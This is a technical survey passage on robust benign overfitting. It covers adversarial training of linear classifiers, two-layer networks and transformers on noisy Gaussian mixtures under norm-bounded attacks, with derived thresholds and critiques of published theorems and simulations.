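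Because ŵ spreads its weight over so many coordinates, the ℓ∞ restriction barely limits the attacker. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.0145 in every coordinate has Euclidean length 14.5, only 25% more than the 11.6 that an unrestricted ℓ2 attacker needs.

The largest attack that the direction μ can withstand depends on how the length of μ is spread across its coordinates. If μ has s nonzero coordinates of equal size, its ℓ∞ threshold is ‖μ‖/√s, the size of each nonzero coordinate. An attack of that size can move both cluster centres to the origin, so no classifier is robust. The table gives directly calculated thresholds for several attack norms.

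| Attack norm | ŵ | Direction μ, spread evenly | Direction μ, on 100 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 11.6 | 40 | 40 |
| ℓ4 | 0.42 | 1.3 | 12.6 |
| ℓ10 | 0.056 | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.014 | 0.04 | 4 |

The column for ŵ assumes that μ is spread evenly. Concentrating μ on 100 coordinates raises the column's entries for p > 2 by only about 4%, because almost all of the weight that the attacker exploits is noise. The attacker can then leave those 100 coordinates untouched and still reach the boundary at ε ≈ 0.015. The direction μ has no weight on the other 999,900 coordinates and withstands perturbations more than 250 times as large.

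While the signal is weak, the threshold of ŵ is approximately

√(π/2) · (1 − 2η)‖μ‖²√n/d.

If n is fixed and ‖μ‖ grows like d^r, this is of order d^(2r − 1), which shrinks as the dimension grows for every r below 1/2. Under ℓ2 attacks, by contrast, ŵ can withstand a growing ε for every r above 1/4. A strong signal does not remove the difficulty either. As ‖μ‖ grows, the ℓ∞ threshold of ŵ levels off at

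√(π/2) · (1 − 2η)/(2√(η(1 − η)n)),

or about 0.17 in the example. The ℓ2 ceiling rises with the number of dimensions, but this one does not depend on d, since the extra room for fitting wrong labels comes with an equally large increase in the spread of the weights.

### The training labels remain easy to fit robustly

Direct calculation gives upper and lower bounds on the ℓ∞ margin of the training data, which is the limit for a robust fit. The lower bound comes from ŵ, which keeps every training point at least √(d/n) from its boundary and has a spread of at most √d. Dividing the distance by the spread shows that ŵ fits all the labels robustly up to at least ε = 1/√n. In the example with evenly spread μ, the exact limit for ŵ is 0.13.

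For the upper bound, take any weighted average v of the signed examples yᵢxᵢ. The smallest attacked training score is at most the average one, and

wᵀv − ε‖w‖₁ ≤ ‖w‖₁(max |vⱼ| − ε),

where the maximum runs over the coordinates of v. A robust fit is therefore impossible once ε exceeds the largest absolute coordinate of v. Now give half of the total weight to the mislabelled examples and half to the others. The contributions of μ cancel, and each coordinate of v is normal with variance 1/(4η(1 − η)n). With high probability, the largest of the d coordinates is then at most about

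√(2 log(2d)) / (2√(η(1 − η)n)).

This is 0.90 in the example for any μ. The ℓ∞ margin is thus of order 1/√n, ignoring a logarithmic factor and the dependence on η. For any ε between 0.02 and 0.13, ŵ robustly fits all 100 labels, including the ten wrong ones, but an attacker can make it misclassify almost every test point.

### What the published theorem allows

For p > 2, Chen and colleagues state a condition on ε that is stricter than their robust bound requires, by a factor of ‖μ‖. The condition keeps the attack term at most of order ‖μ‖/√d, which stays bounded, but the robust bound only requires the term to stay below B, their growing lower bound on the centre distance.

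The table compares the two conditions (with all constants set to 1) to the direct calculation for ŵ in the same example. The theorem excludes p = ∞, so the last row shows the limit of its conditions as p grows.

| Attack norm | Stated condition, ‖μ‖/d^(1/q) | Permitted by the bound, ‖μ‖²/d^(1/q) | Threshold of ŵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ4 | 0.0013 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| ℓ10 | 0.00016 | 0.006 | 0.056 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.00004 | 0.0016 | 0.014 |

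The bound and the threshold of ŵ differ by a factor of roughly 10 because the proof loses a factor of √n, as it does under ℓ2 attacks. In the published version, Chen and colleagues still describe their condition on ε for robust accuracy as "slightly stronger" than the one for clean accuracy. The clean condition requires ε to be at most of order ‖μ‖/d^(1/q − 1/2), so the two conditions differ by a factor of √d, which is 1,000 here.

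### Adversarial training now removes small weights

Everything so far about ŵ concerns ordinary training. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks instead minimises a mixture of the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that the coefficient of the ℓ1 norm grows with ε.

The effect on the individual weights follows from the constrained form of the problem, which minimises ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖₁. Give each constraint a multiplier and set the derivative to zero. The solution then points along

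**Tε(v), with v = Σᵢ pᵢyᵢxᵢ, pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ pᵢ = 1,**

where Tε moves every coordinate towards zero by ε and sets it to zero if its absolute value is below ε. In other words, the classifier points along a weighted average of the signed examples after the attacker has shrunk that average as much as possible. In the data set with two examples, for instance, all the weight falls on x₁ = (1/2, 1/4) when ε = 0.1, and the direction is that of (0.4, 0.15), in agreement with the earlier table.

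In the mixture with 100 examples, the noise in each coordinate of v has a standard deviation of about 1/√n = 0.1, so training with ε = 0.02 removes only about 15% of the weights when μ is spread evenly. The ℓ∞ threshold rises from 0.0145 to 0.0157, which is still below 0.02, so the classifier fails against perturbations of the size it trained on. Removing most of the noise requires a training ε of 0.1 or more.

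The same approximations that gave m and a also show what happens at larger ε. Suppose k coordinates of Tε(v) are nonzero, with k well above n log n, and let q now stand for the total weight on the mislabelled examples. An example with weight pᵢ gains about kpᵢ from its own noise vector. A correctly labelled example also gains μᵀTε(v), and a mislabelled one loses the same amount. All the scores have to be equal, which gives

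2μᵀTε(v) = (k/n)(q − η)/(η(1 − η)).

At ε = 0, k equals d and the equation reproduces the weight in ŵ. As ε grows, fewer coordinates remain to fit the wrong labels, as if the data had fewer dimensions.

The next table applies this calculation to the two choices of μ, both of length 40. The columns headed "withstands" give the largest test-time ε that leaves a safety distance of 3 units between the attacked cluster centre and the boundary.

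| Training ε | Centre distance, μ spread evenly | Withstands | Centre distance, μ on 100 coordinates | Withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 | 0.011 | 11.6 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 9.3 | 0.014 | 21.9 | 0.051 |
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 0.010 | 28.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | none | 26.5 | 0.26 |

With a sparse signal, adversarial training improves both clean and robust accuracy. The informative coordinates of v are far above ε, so training keeps them while removing most of the noise. At a training ε of 0.3, only about 2% of the weights are nonzero. Wrong labels become harder to fit, and the mislabelled examples' share of the weight rises from 12% to 36%, but removing the noise helps accuracy more than this hurts it.

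The perturbation a classifier withstands depends on the ε used in training. A classifier trained with ε = 0.15 withstands only about 0.10, so it fails at 0.15 even though it robustly fits every training label at that size. One trained with ε = 0.2 robustly fits the labels at 0.2 and withstands 0.15, so it is an example of robust benign overfitting at ε = 0.15. The ordinary classifier ŵ fails at a tenth of that perturbation. Under ℓ2 attacks, no training ε below m could have this effect.

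The gain is small when the signal is spread evenly. Each informative coordinate has size 0.04, well below the noise of 0.1, so a cut that removes most of the noise also removes most of the signal. The cut can still help somewhat because a large coordinate of v is more likely to have the correct sign. But beyond a training ε of about 0.1, the loss of centre distance outweighs the smaller spread, and at 0.3 even the clean error rises to about 0.16.

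Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find a similar loss in their exact limits for correctly labelled clusters with n/d fixed. Their μ has independent normal coordinates, so its length is spread across many coordinates. As long as some classifier fits the training data robustly, a stronger ℓ∞ attack in training lowers clean accuracy. Once no robust fit exists, clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training attack up to a point that depends on n/d, then falls. Their simulations in 400 dimensions closely match the predicted curves, but none of them uses a sparse μ.

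### Small ℓ1 norms without label noise

No one has proved matching upper and lower thresholds in ε for the robust maximum-margin classifier on noisy mixtures under ℓ∞ attacks. Chen and colleagues bound the error only from above and only for finite p. The exact results of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, and those that Vilucchio and colleagues use for robustly trained linear classifiers, require n and d to grow in proportion. The calculation above is an approximation for d much larger than n, with no proven error bound. The best available theorems about the effect of a small ℓ1 norm use other data models.

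Tsilivis and colleagues assume that some linear rule w* labels every point correctly and keeps the same label throughout the ℓ∞ ball around it, an assumption that random label flips violate. They bound the robust test error of classifiers that maximise the robust margin under a limit on either the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm of the weights. Up to a common factor of 1/(2√n), the attack adds ε‖w*‖₁ to the bound for the ℓ1 limit and ε√d‖w*‖ for the ℓ2 limit.

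If w* has four coordinates equal to 1 and the rest zero in 512 dimensions, these terms are 4ε and about 45ε. If all 512 coordinates equal 1, both are 512ε. The part of the bound that remains without an attack is smaller under the ℓ2 limit when w* uses all coordinates but each input has only a few nonzero ones, so a small ℓ1 norm is not always the best defence against ℓ∞ attacks.

Their simulations compare gradient descent with coordinate descent, which leads to a small ℓ1 norm. They measured the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy:

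- With a rule that uses four coordinates and inputs that use all 512, coordinate descent had the smaller gap even without an attack, and adversarial training widened its lead.
- With a rule that uses all 512 coordinates, the two methods performed similarly without an attack. Under attack, coordinate descent led by more than 20 percentage points when training examples were few, although the bounds predicted roughly equal performance.
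- With a rule that uses all coordinates and inputs that use only a few, coordinate descent had no advantage.

Changing how the weights are parameterised, rather than the optimiser, can also produce a small ℓ1 norm. Tsilivis and colleagues write each weight as a difference of two squares, u₊² − u₋², and run gradient descent on u₊ and u₋. The model can represent the same linear classifiers as before, but training now favours those with a small ℓ1 norm. Their theorem guarantees only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the ℓ1 norm, not that it reaches the minimum. In the simulations, this model performed much like coordinate descent.

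### Small ℓ1 norms with noisy labels

As the training ε approaches the ℓ∞ margin, all these methods converge to the maximum ℓ1-margin classifier. This is the weight vector with the smallest ℓ1 norm that gives every training example a score of at least 1. Its behaviour on noisy labels therefore matters for strong adversarial training, even though its definition involves no attack.

Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2022), in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers*, determine its clean error for a different kind of data. They draw all inputs from a single standard Gaussian without clusters, label each by the sign of w*ᵀx for a sparse w*, and allow a constant share of random label flips. Measured against the true labels, the error is

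√(c/log(d/n)), up to a correction of order 1/log^(3/4)(d/n),

where c depends only on the noise. The bounds match from above and below for d between a constant times n and exp(c′n^(1/5)). Overfitting is benign in the sense that the error tends to zero as d/n grows, but the convergence is extremely slow. Halving the leading term requires log(d/n) to quadruple. With 100 examples in a million dimensions, d/n would have to rise from 10⁴ to 10¹⁶.

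Methods that limit the ℓ1 norm without fitting every label reach much faster rates on the same problem. Stojanovic and colleagues conclude that fitting the noise harms the maximum ℓ1-margin classifier. Even when the labels are correct, its error falls only as (‖w*‖₁²/n)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, so it hardly benefits from the sparsity of w*. They attribute this slow rate to overfitting on examples near the true boundary.

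In *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) show that an ℓr norm with r between 1 and 2 does far better. They use the same Gaussian inputs and noisy labels, with a true rule that depends on a single coordinate, and study the classifier with the smallest ℓr norm that gives every example a score of at least 1. They measure the squared distance between its normalised weight vector and the true one.

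| Norm of the weights | Squared error in direction for d = n², apart from logarithms when 1 < r < 2 |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 | of order 1/log(d/n) |
| ℓr with r = 1.1 | at most n^(−1) |
| ℓr with r = 1.2 | at most n^(−0.6) |
| ℓ2 | does not tend to zero |

Donhauser and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between finding the signal and spreading out the noise. A norm close to ℓ1 helps the classifier find the informative coordinate, but it also makes the classifier fit wrong labels with few coordinates, so each of those coordinates matters more. The ℓ2 norm spreads the noise harmlessly but also spreads the signal. An intermediate norm can do both well enough, and for d much larger than n² it can reach the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no classifier that fits all the noisy labels can have a squared error below a constant times n/d.

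This ranking of the norms does not carry over directly to the mixture. Without clusters, many inputs lie close to the true boundary, so the clean error is small only if the classifier's direction is almost exactly right. In the mixture, ŵ can have near-optimal clean error even when it is more than 60 degrees from μ, and the ℓ2 norm is good enough on clean data. The mixed norm of adversarial training also differs from an ℓr norm, although the effects of both lie between those of ℓ1 and ℓ2.

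A small clean error in these theorems also does not imply robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose the true rule uses one coordinate and the squared error in direction is 0.01, so the error vector has length about 0.1. If this error is spread over a million coordinates like Gaussian noise, its ℓ1 norm is about 80, compared with 1 for the true rule. The attacker can then move points towards the boundary roughly 80 times as far as under the true rule.

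*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* varies both the attack and the regularization norm. It adds a penalty λ‖w‖ᵣʳ to the adversarial training loss, tunes λ for each r, and derives exact errors for single-Gaussian inputs as n and d grow in proportion. The theory allows noisy labels. With n = d, the paper finds that the best r falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as the size ε of the ℓ∞ attack grows, so for some range of ε an intermediate r does better than both r = 1 and r = 2.

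The ℓ1 penalty has its clearest advantage over ℓ2 when n/d is small and ε is large. The advantage comes from reducing the share of points that the classifier gets right before the attack and wrong after it. As n/d tends to zero, this share vanishes under the ℓ1 penalty but not under the ℓ2 or ℓ3 penalty. These results support using a norm closer to ℓ1 to defend against strong ℓ∞ attacks. But because a tuned penalty generally leaves some wrong labels unfitted, they do not establish how large an attack a classifier can withstand while fitting every wrong label.

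## What do experiments show, and does the result extend to neural networks?

Chen and colleagues tested their theorems on simulated mixtures with standard Gaussian noise. Each run used 50 training examples, 2,000 test points and 10% wrong labels. All coordinates of μ were equal, and its length was d^0.2, d^0.3 or d^0.4, with d up to about 2,500. Training took 1,000 steps of size 0.001 from a random start, with ε = 0.1 for ℓ2 attacks and 0.01 for ℓ∞ attacks. They averaged ten runs for each setting.

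The training error always reached zero. With ‖μ‖ = d^0.3 or d^0.4, the clean and robust test errors fell steadily towards 0.1, the label-noise rate, as d grew. With ‖μ‖ = d^0.2, they fell at first and then rose. This matches the theorems, which require ‖μ‖ to grow faster than d^(1/4). In supplementary runs on the same data, Chen and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a two-layer neural network and found very similar trends.

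None of these simulations satisfies the conditions of the theorems. For n = 50, the condition d ≥ Cn² log(n/δ) requires at least 9,800 dimensions even if C is 1. The two larger values of ‖μ‖ also make ρ greater than 1 at every dimension tested, and the proof only covers noise rates up to 2.5%. The results therefore suggest that, under very small attacks, overfitting stays benign well outside the range of the theorems.

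### The tested attacks are too weak to cause failure

The formulas for a and m show how far these attacks are from the point of failure, and the table gives both distances for d = 1,000. The values are reduced by 2.5% because the noise vectors overlap noticeably with only 20 dimensions per example. This correction follows from the exact condition for fixed n/d.

| ‖μ‖ | Centre distance a | Training margin m |
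|---|---|---|
| d^0.2 = 4.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| d^0.3 = 7.9 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| d^0.4 = 15.8 | 5.1 | 6.8 |

In the second row, an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.1 raises the error of ŵ by less than 0.0001. An attack with ε = 5 would have been a meaningful test, because direct calculation predicts that ŵ still fits all 50 labels robustly at that size but has a robust test error of about 0.91. For ℓ∞ attacks, the threshold of ŵ in this setting is about 0.15, but the largest ε in any simulation was 0.02.

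Chen and colleagues also varied ε, up to 0.2 for ℓ2 attacks, and found that a larger ε generally raised the robust error. Because all these values are below m, ℓ2 adversarial training has the same limit for each of them. Any difference in robust error in the limit comes from the stronger attack at test time.

The simulated classifiers had probably not reached the limit direction. If each initial weight has standard deviation 1/√d, the starting vector has length about 1, and training hardly changes the part of it perpendicular to the training examples. For d = 1,000 and ‖μ‖ = d^0.3, a rough direct estimate gives a length of 1.2 for the part learned in 1,000 steps. The random start is then still a large part of the weight vector, and the centre distance is about 3 instead of 3.7.

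The random start could also explain why the error for ‖μ‖ = d^0.2 began to rise within the tested range. The formula for a puts the limit classifier's turning point at about 5,000 dimensions. With the random start included, the estimated centre distance peaks below 1,000 dimensions, which fits the reported curves better.

### Robust overfitting on images

Before these theorems, experiments on photographs had found that overfitting harms robustness. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained image classifiers against projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps to raise the loss while staying within the budget ε. The robust test error reached its minimum soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose for the rest of training while the robust training loss kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and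 found it on every data set they tried.

| Data set | Attack | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

Early stopping alone matched most of the progress reported for newer training methods. Penalties on the weights and most forms of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. The linear classifier with ‖μ‖ = 400 and a training ε of 130 also loses its robustness late in training, but the wrong labels cause that loss. Rice and colleagues did not flip any labels, so their result must have another explanation, or at least another source of hard-to-fit examples.

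Chen and colleagues tested whether the distribution of the images could explain robust overfitting. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to CIFAR-10, kept only the images with a high probability under it, and adversarially trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on those. Robust overfitting was much milder on the filtered images than on the original ones, and it nearly disappeared when they used only two classes of filtered images, aeroplanes and cars.

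They read this as partial support for the theorem, but the filter also discards unusual images, which alone might explain the result. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) ranked training images by quality and found almost no robust overfitting when training on the better half. Overfitting grew worse as more low-quality images were kept, whereas it remained prominent at most training set sizes when images were removed at random. A fair test of the Gaussian explanation would compare the filtered images with an equally easy set chosen without the mixture. The filtered images also may not have the nearly orthogonal noise that the theorem relies on.

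Later experiments found that robust overfitting also depends on the size of the attack and the amount of training data. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is more severe for larger ε and relatively mild at 2/255. This is at least consistent with the linear theory, in which small attacks are harmless. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added images from a generative model, sometimes a million or more, and found that robust overfitting eased as their number grew. Robust training accuracy also fell, so the networks fit their training data less closely.

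Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the effect to particular images. They trained 60 models of each network type with six adversarial methods and evaluated each model at its most robust point. All 60 models of MobileNet-V2, a small network, misclassified the same 8,979 training images under attack. The number was 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10, the largest network. Because the number falls as networks get larger, they conclude that the smaller networks cannot represent the features that would identify these images robustly, and that corrupted data is not the cause.

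For a network with this limitation, such an image resembles a mislabelled example. The label does not follow from any feature the network can use, so the network can fit the image only by memorising its noise. Lee and Chung prove a version of this for two-layer networks in adversarial distillation, where a student network learns from the predictions of a robust teacher. The student memorises the noise in images it cannot learn when the teacher is confident about them, but not when the teacher is uncertain. The memorised noise eventually overwhelms the robust signal the student has learned. In their theory, a few such images are enough to cause this, between a constant number and order log d.

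### Theorems for neural networks

Three results give upper bounds on the robust error of networks trained on mixture-like data. Wang and colleagues cover two-layer networks, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (April 2026) covers a simplified vision transformer, and Kumano (October 2026) covers linear transformers. The table lists their assumptions for ℓ2 attacks, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and C and c are constants.

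| Result | Data | Wrong labels | Attack size | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two clusters with log-concave noise | Up to a small constant share | ε ≤ ‖μ‖²√(n/d)/C | At most η + 2exp(−c(‖μ‖²√(n/d)/C − ε)²) |
| *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* | One signal patch among patches of Gaussian noise | None | Up to a constant times ‖μ‖ in each patch | At most exp(−c(‖μ‖ − ε)²/σ²) |
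| Kumano | Gaussian clusters, rotated differently for each task | None | ε < ‖μ‖ | Lowest possible plus order 1/√T + 1/N, for T training tasks and N examples per task |

Only the first row concerns robust benign overfitting as defined here, because the other two have no wrong labels to fit.

### Two-layer networks with wrong labels

Wang and colleagues use a network whose output is the sum of half the hidden units minus the sum of the other half. They train only the weights inside the units. The units start in pairs with identical weights and opposite signs in the output, so the initial output is zero. The initial weights are so small that the first training step outweighs them.

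After that step, the network already fits every training label, including the wrong ones, as the linear classifier does. The rest of the proof also closely follows the linear case. The training path stays close to that of ordinary training as long as ε is at most ‖μ‖.

For ReLU units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, the signal ‖μ‖ must exceed (d/n)^(1/4) by a logarithmic factor. Up to that factor, the threshold is the same as for linear classifiers. The theorem still requires d ≥ Cn‖μ‖², so it covers only weak signals and doesn't address the ceiling that wrong labels impose on strong signals.

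A second theorem gives a lower bound on the robust error of every classifier, including neural networks. When ε is below ‖μ‖, the bound depends on how much the two clusters overlap after the attacker moves them toward each other. It therefore describes what is possible when μ is known, and does not show that a trained network fails at any ε below ‖μ‖. Wang and colleagues say that the question remains open for attacks of moderate strength.

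Their simulations do not settle this either. They trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units on 100 examples, 10% of them mislabeled, with ‖μ‖ from 1 to 10 and d from 1,000 to 18,000. In the main comparison, ε was 0.1‖μ‖. The networks reached 100% robust training accuracy. The boundary between low and high clean accuracy was at d of order ‖μ‖⁴, and they report that the boundary for robust accuracy was at d of order ‖μ‖².

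For a linear classifier, the formula for a predicts the second scaling only when ε is well above 2, which at this ratio means ‖μ‖ well above 20, but ε was at most 1 in the simulations. A linear classifier with near-optimal clean error has a centre distance of about 3 or more, so attacks this small could not have produced a sharp difference between clean and robust accuracy. The same probably holds for the networks, given how similar they were to linear classifiers.

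### A network that fits robustly and fails on new points

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, prove that a network can fail in this way. Each input consists of several patches. One contains the signal, a fixed vector multiplied by the label, and the others contain Gaussian noise perpendicular to the signal. All labels are correct. The two-layer convolutional network applies the same weights to every patch. The training attack acts only along the signal and can cancel all but roughly 1/√d of the signal's length.

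Training goes through three phases:

1. The network learns the signal until it can classify clean inputs.
2. Learning of the signal almost stops, because little of it is left after the attack.
3. The network memorises the noise patches of each training example, which makes the attacked examples easy to fit.

The clean test error and the robust training error both tend to zero, but the robust test error is at least about 1/2. A classifier that used only the signal direction would be robust, because the noise is perpendicular to that direction and the attack never completely cancels the signal.

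The linear classifier ŵ has the same combination of errors, apart from the label noise, when ε lies between a and m. The example with ‖μ‖ = 40 and ε = 20 shows that linear models can account for the pattern, although Li and Li chose a non-linear network because they thought linear models could not.

The simulation supports the claim of memorisation, but not the claim that the low robust accuracy on test points was avoidable. With 20 training examples, robust accuracy was 100% on the training set and 17.5% on test points, and clean test accuracy was 98.5%. The attack had size 10, the length of the signal, so the attacker could erase the signal and no classifier could have had a robust accuracy above 50%.

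### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to set how much each patch contributes to the output. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* uses patch data similar to those of Li and Li, except that the two classes have perpendicular signals μ₊ and μ₋ of equal length. The attacker may move every patch by up to ε.

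The condition on the signal is that n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) is at least a constant. For σ = 1 this quantity is ρ, so the theorem covers strong signals, the opposite range from the two-layer theorem. The outcome then depends on the size of the attack:

- If ε is below order ‖μ‖/log h, where h is the width of the attention layer, training resembles ordinary training and attention learns to favour the signal patch.
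- If ε is larger but below a constant times ‖μ‖, the attack prevents attention from learning. The weights stay nearly uniform and the transformer reduces to a linear model. It can still generalise robustly, but it needs a stronger signal and as many times more steps as there are patches.

The exponent (‖μ‖ − ε)²/σ² has the same form as for the ideal direction μ in the linear mixture, and it has no ceiling as the signal grows. This agrees with the linear case for correct labels. Testing whether the ceiling also occurs with attention would require wrong labels.

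The paper proves that no classifier has a robust error below 1/4 once ε reaches ‖μ‖, and calls its range of attacks almost tight. A direct calculation gives a smaller limit of ε = ‖μ‖/√2 ≈ 0.71‖μ‖. The signals μ₊ and μ₋ are √2‖μ‖ apart, so an attacker with this ε can move both to their midpoint. The two classes then look identical, and every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2. The constant in the second regime must therefore be below 0.71.

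In simulations with 2 to 22 training examples, test accuracy changed from low to high roughly along a line of constant ρ. The same boundary appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet after the researchers rescaled the images and added Gaussian noise. The base attack was 5% of the signal length, so these tests, too, mainly examine when a signal is learnable and provide little evidence about how large an attack the network can withstand.

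### Linear transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

Kumano instead studies a transformer that trains on many tasks and then keeps its weights fixed. For a new task, its input includes N clean, correctly labelled examples, and it has to classify one further, attacked point. Each task is a pair of Gaussian clusters, and a random rotation changes the direction of the centres from task to task. The transformer's attention is linear, without the usual softmax.

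A transformer adversarially trained on enough tasks approaches the lowest possible robust error as N grows. It needs at most one layer for each distinct noise variance among the directions in which μ has a component. If there are two or more such variances, ordinary training leaves a constant excess error even with unlimited tasks and examples. With only one, as in the standard noisy mixture, ordinary training also succeeds, consistent with the linear theory, in which the clean and robust optima then coincide.

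The transformer need not fit the labels in its prompt, so the theorem does not concern interpolation. In Kumano's construction, a single layer classifies with a multiple of the averaging classifier x̄, which is the average of the signed examples. By direct calculation, wrong labels in the prompt would then reduce its centre distance by the modest amount already derived for x̄, and the ceiling that limits ŵ would not apply. The constants in the error bound depend on the dimension d, so the bound is informative only when the prompt contains many examples relative to d. Kumano also constructs a case in which one example is enough to reach a given excess error on clean points, but reaching the same excess error under attack takes on the order of √d examples.

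Outside this symmetric case, adversarial training can make a large difference. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that a two-layer network trained normally on patches with robust and non-robust features becomes non-robust, while adversarial training makes it robust. Kumano's experiments on photographs used six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention. Adversarial pretraining raised their robust accuracy on new Caltech-256 classes from 23.8% to 62.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%.
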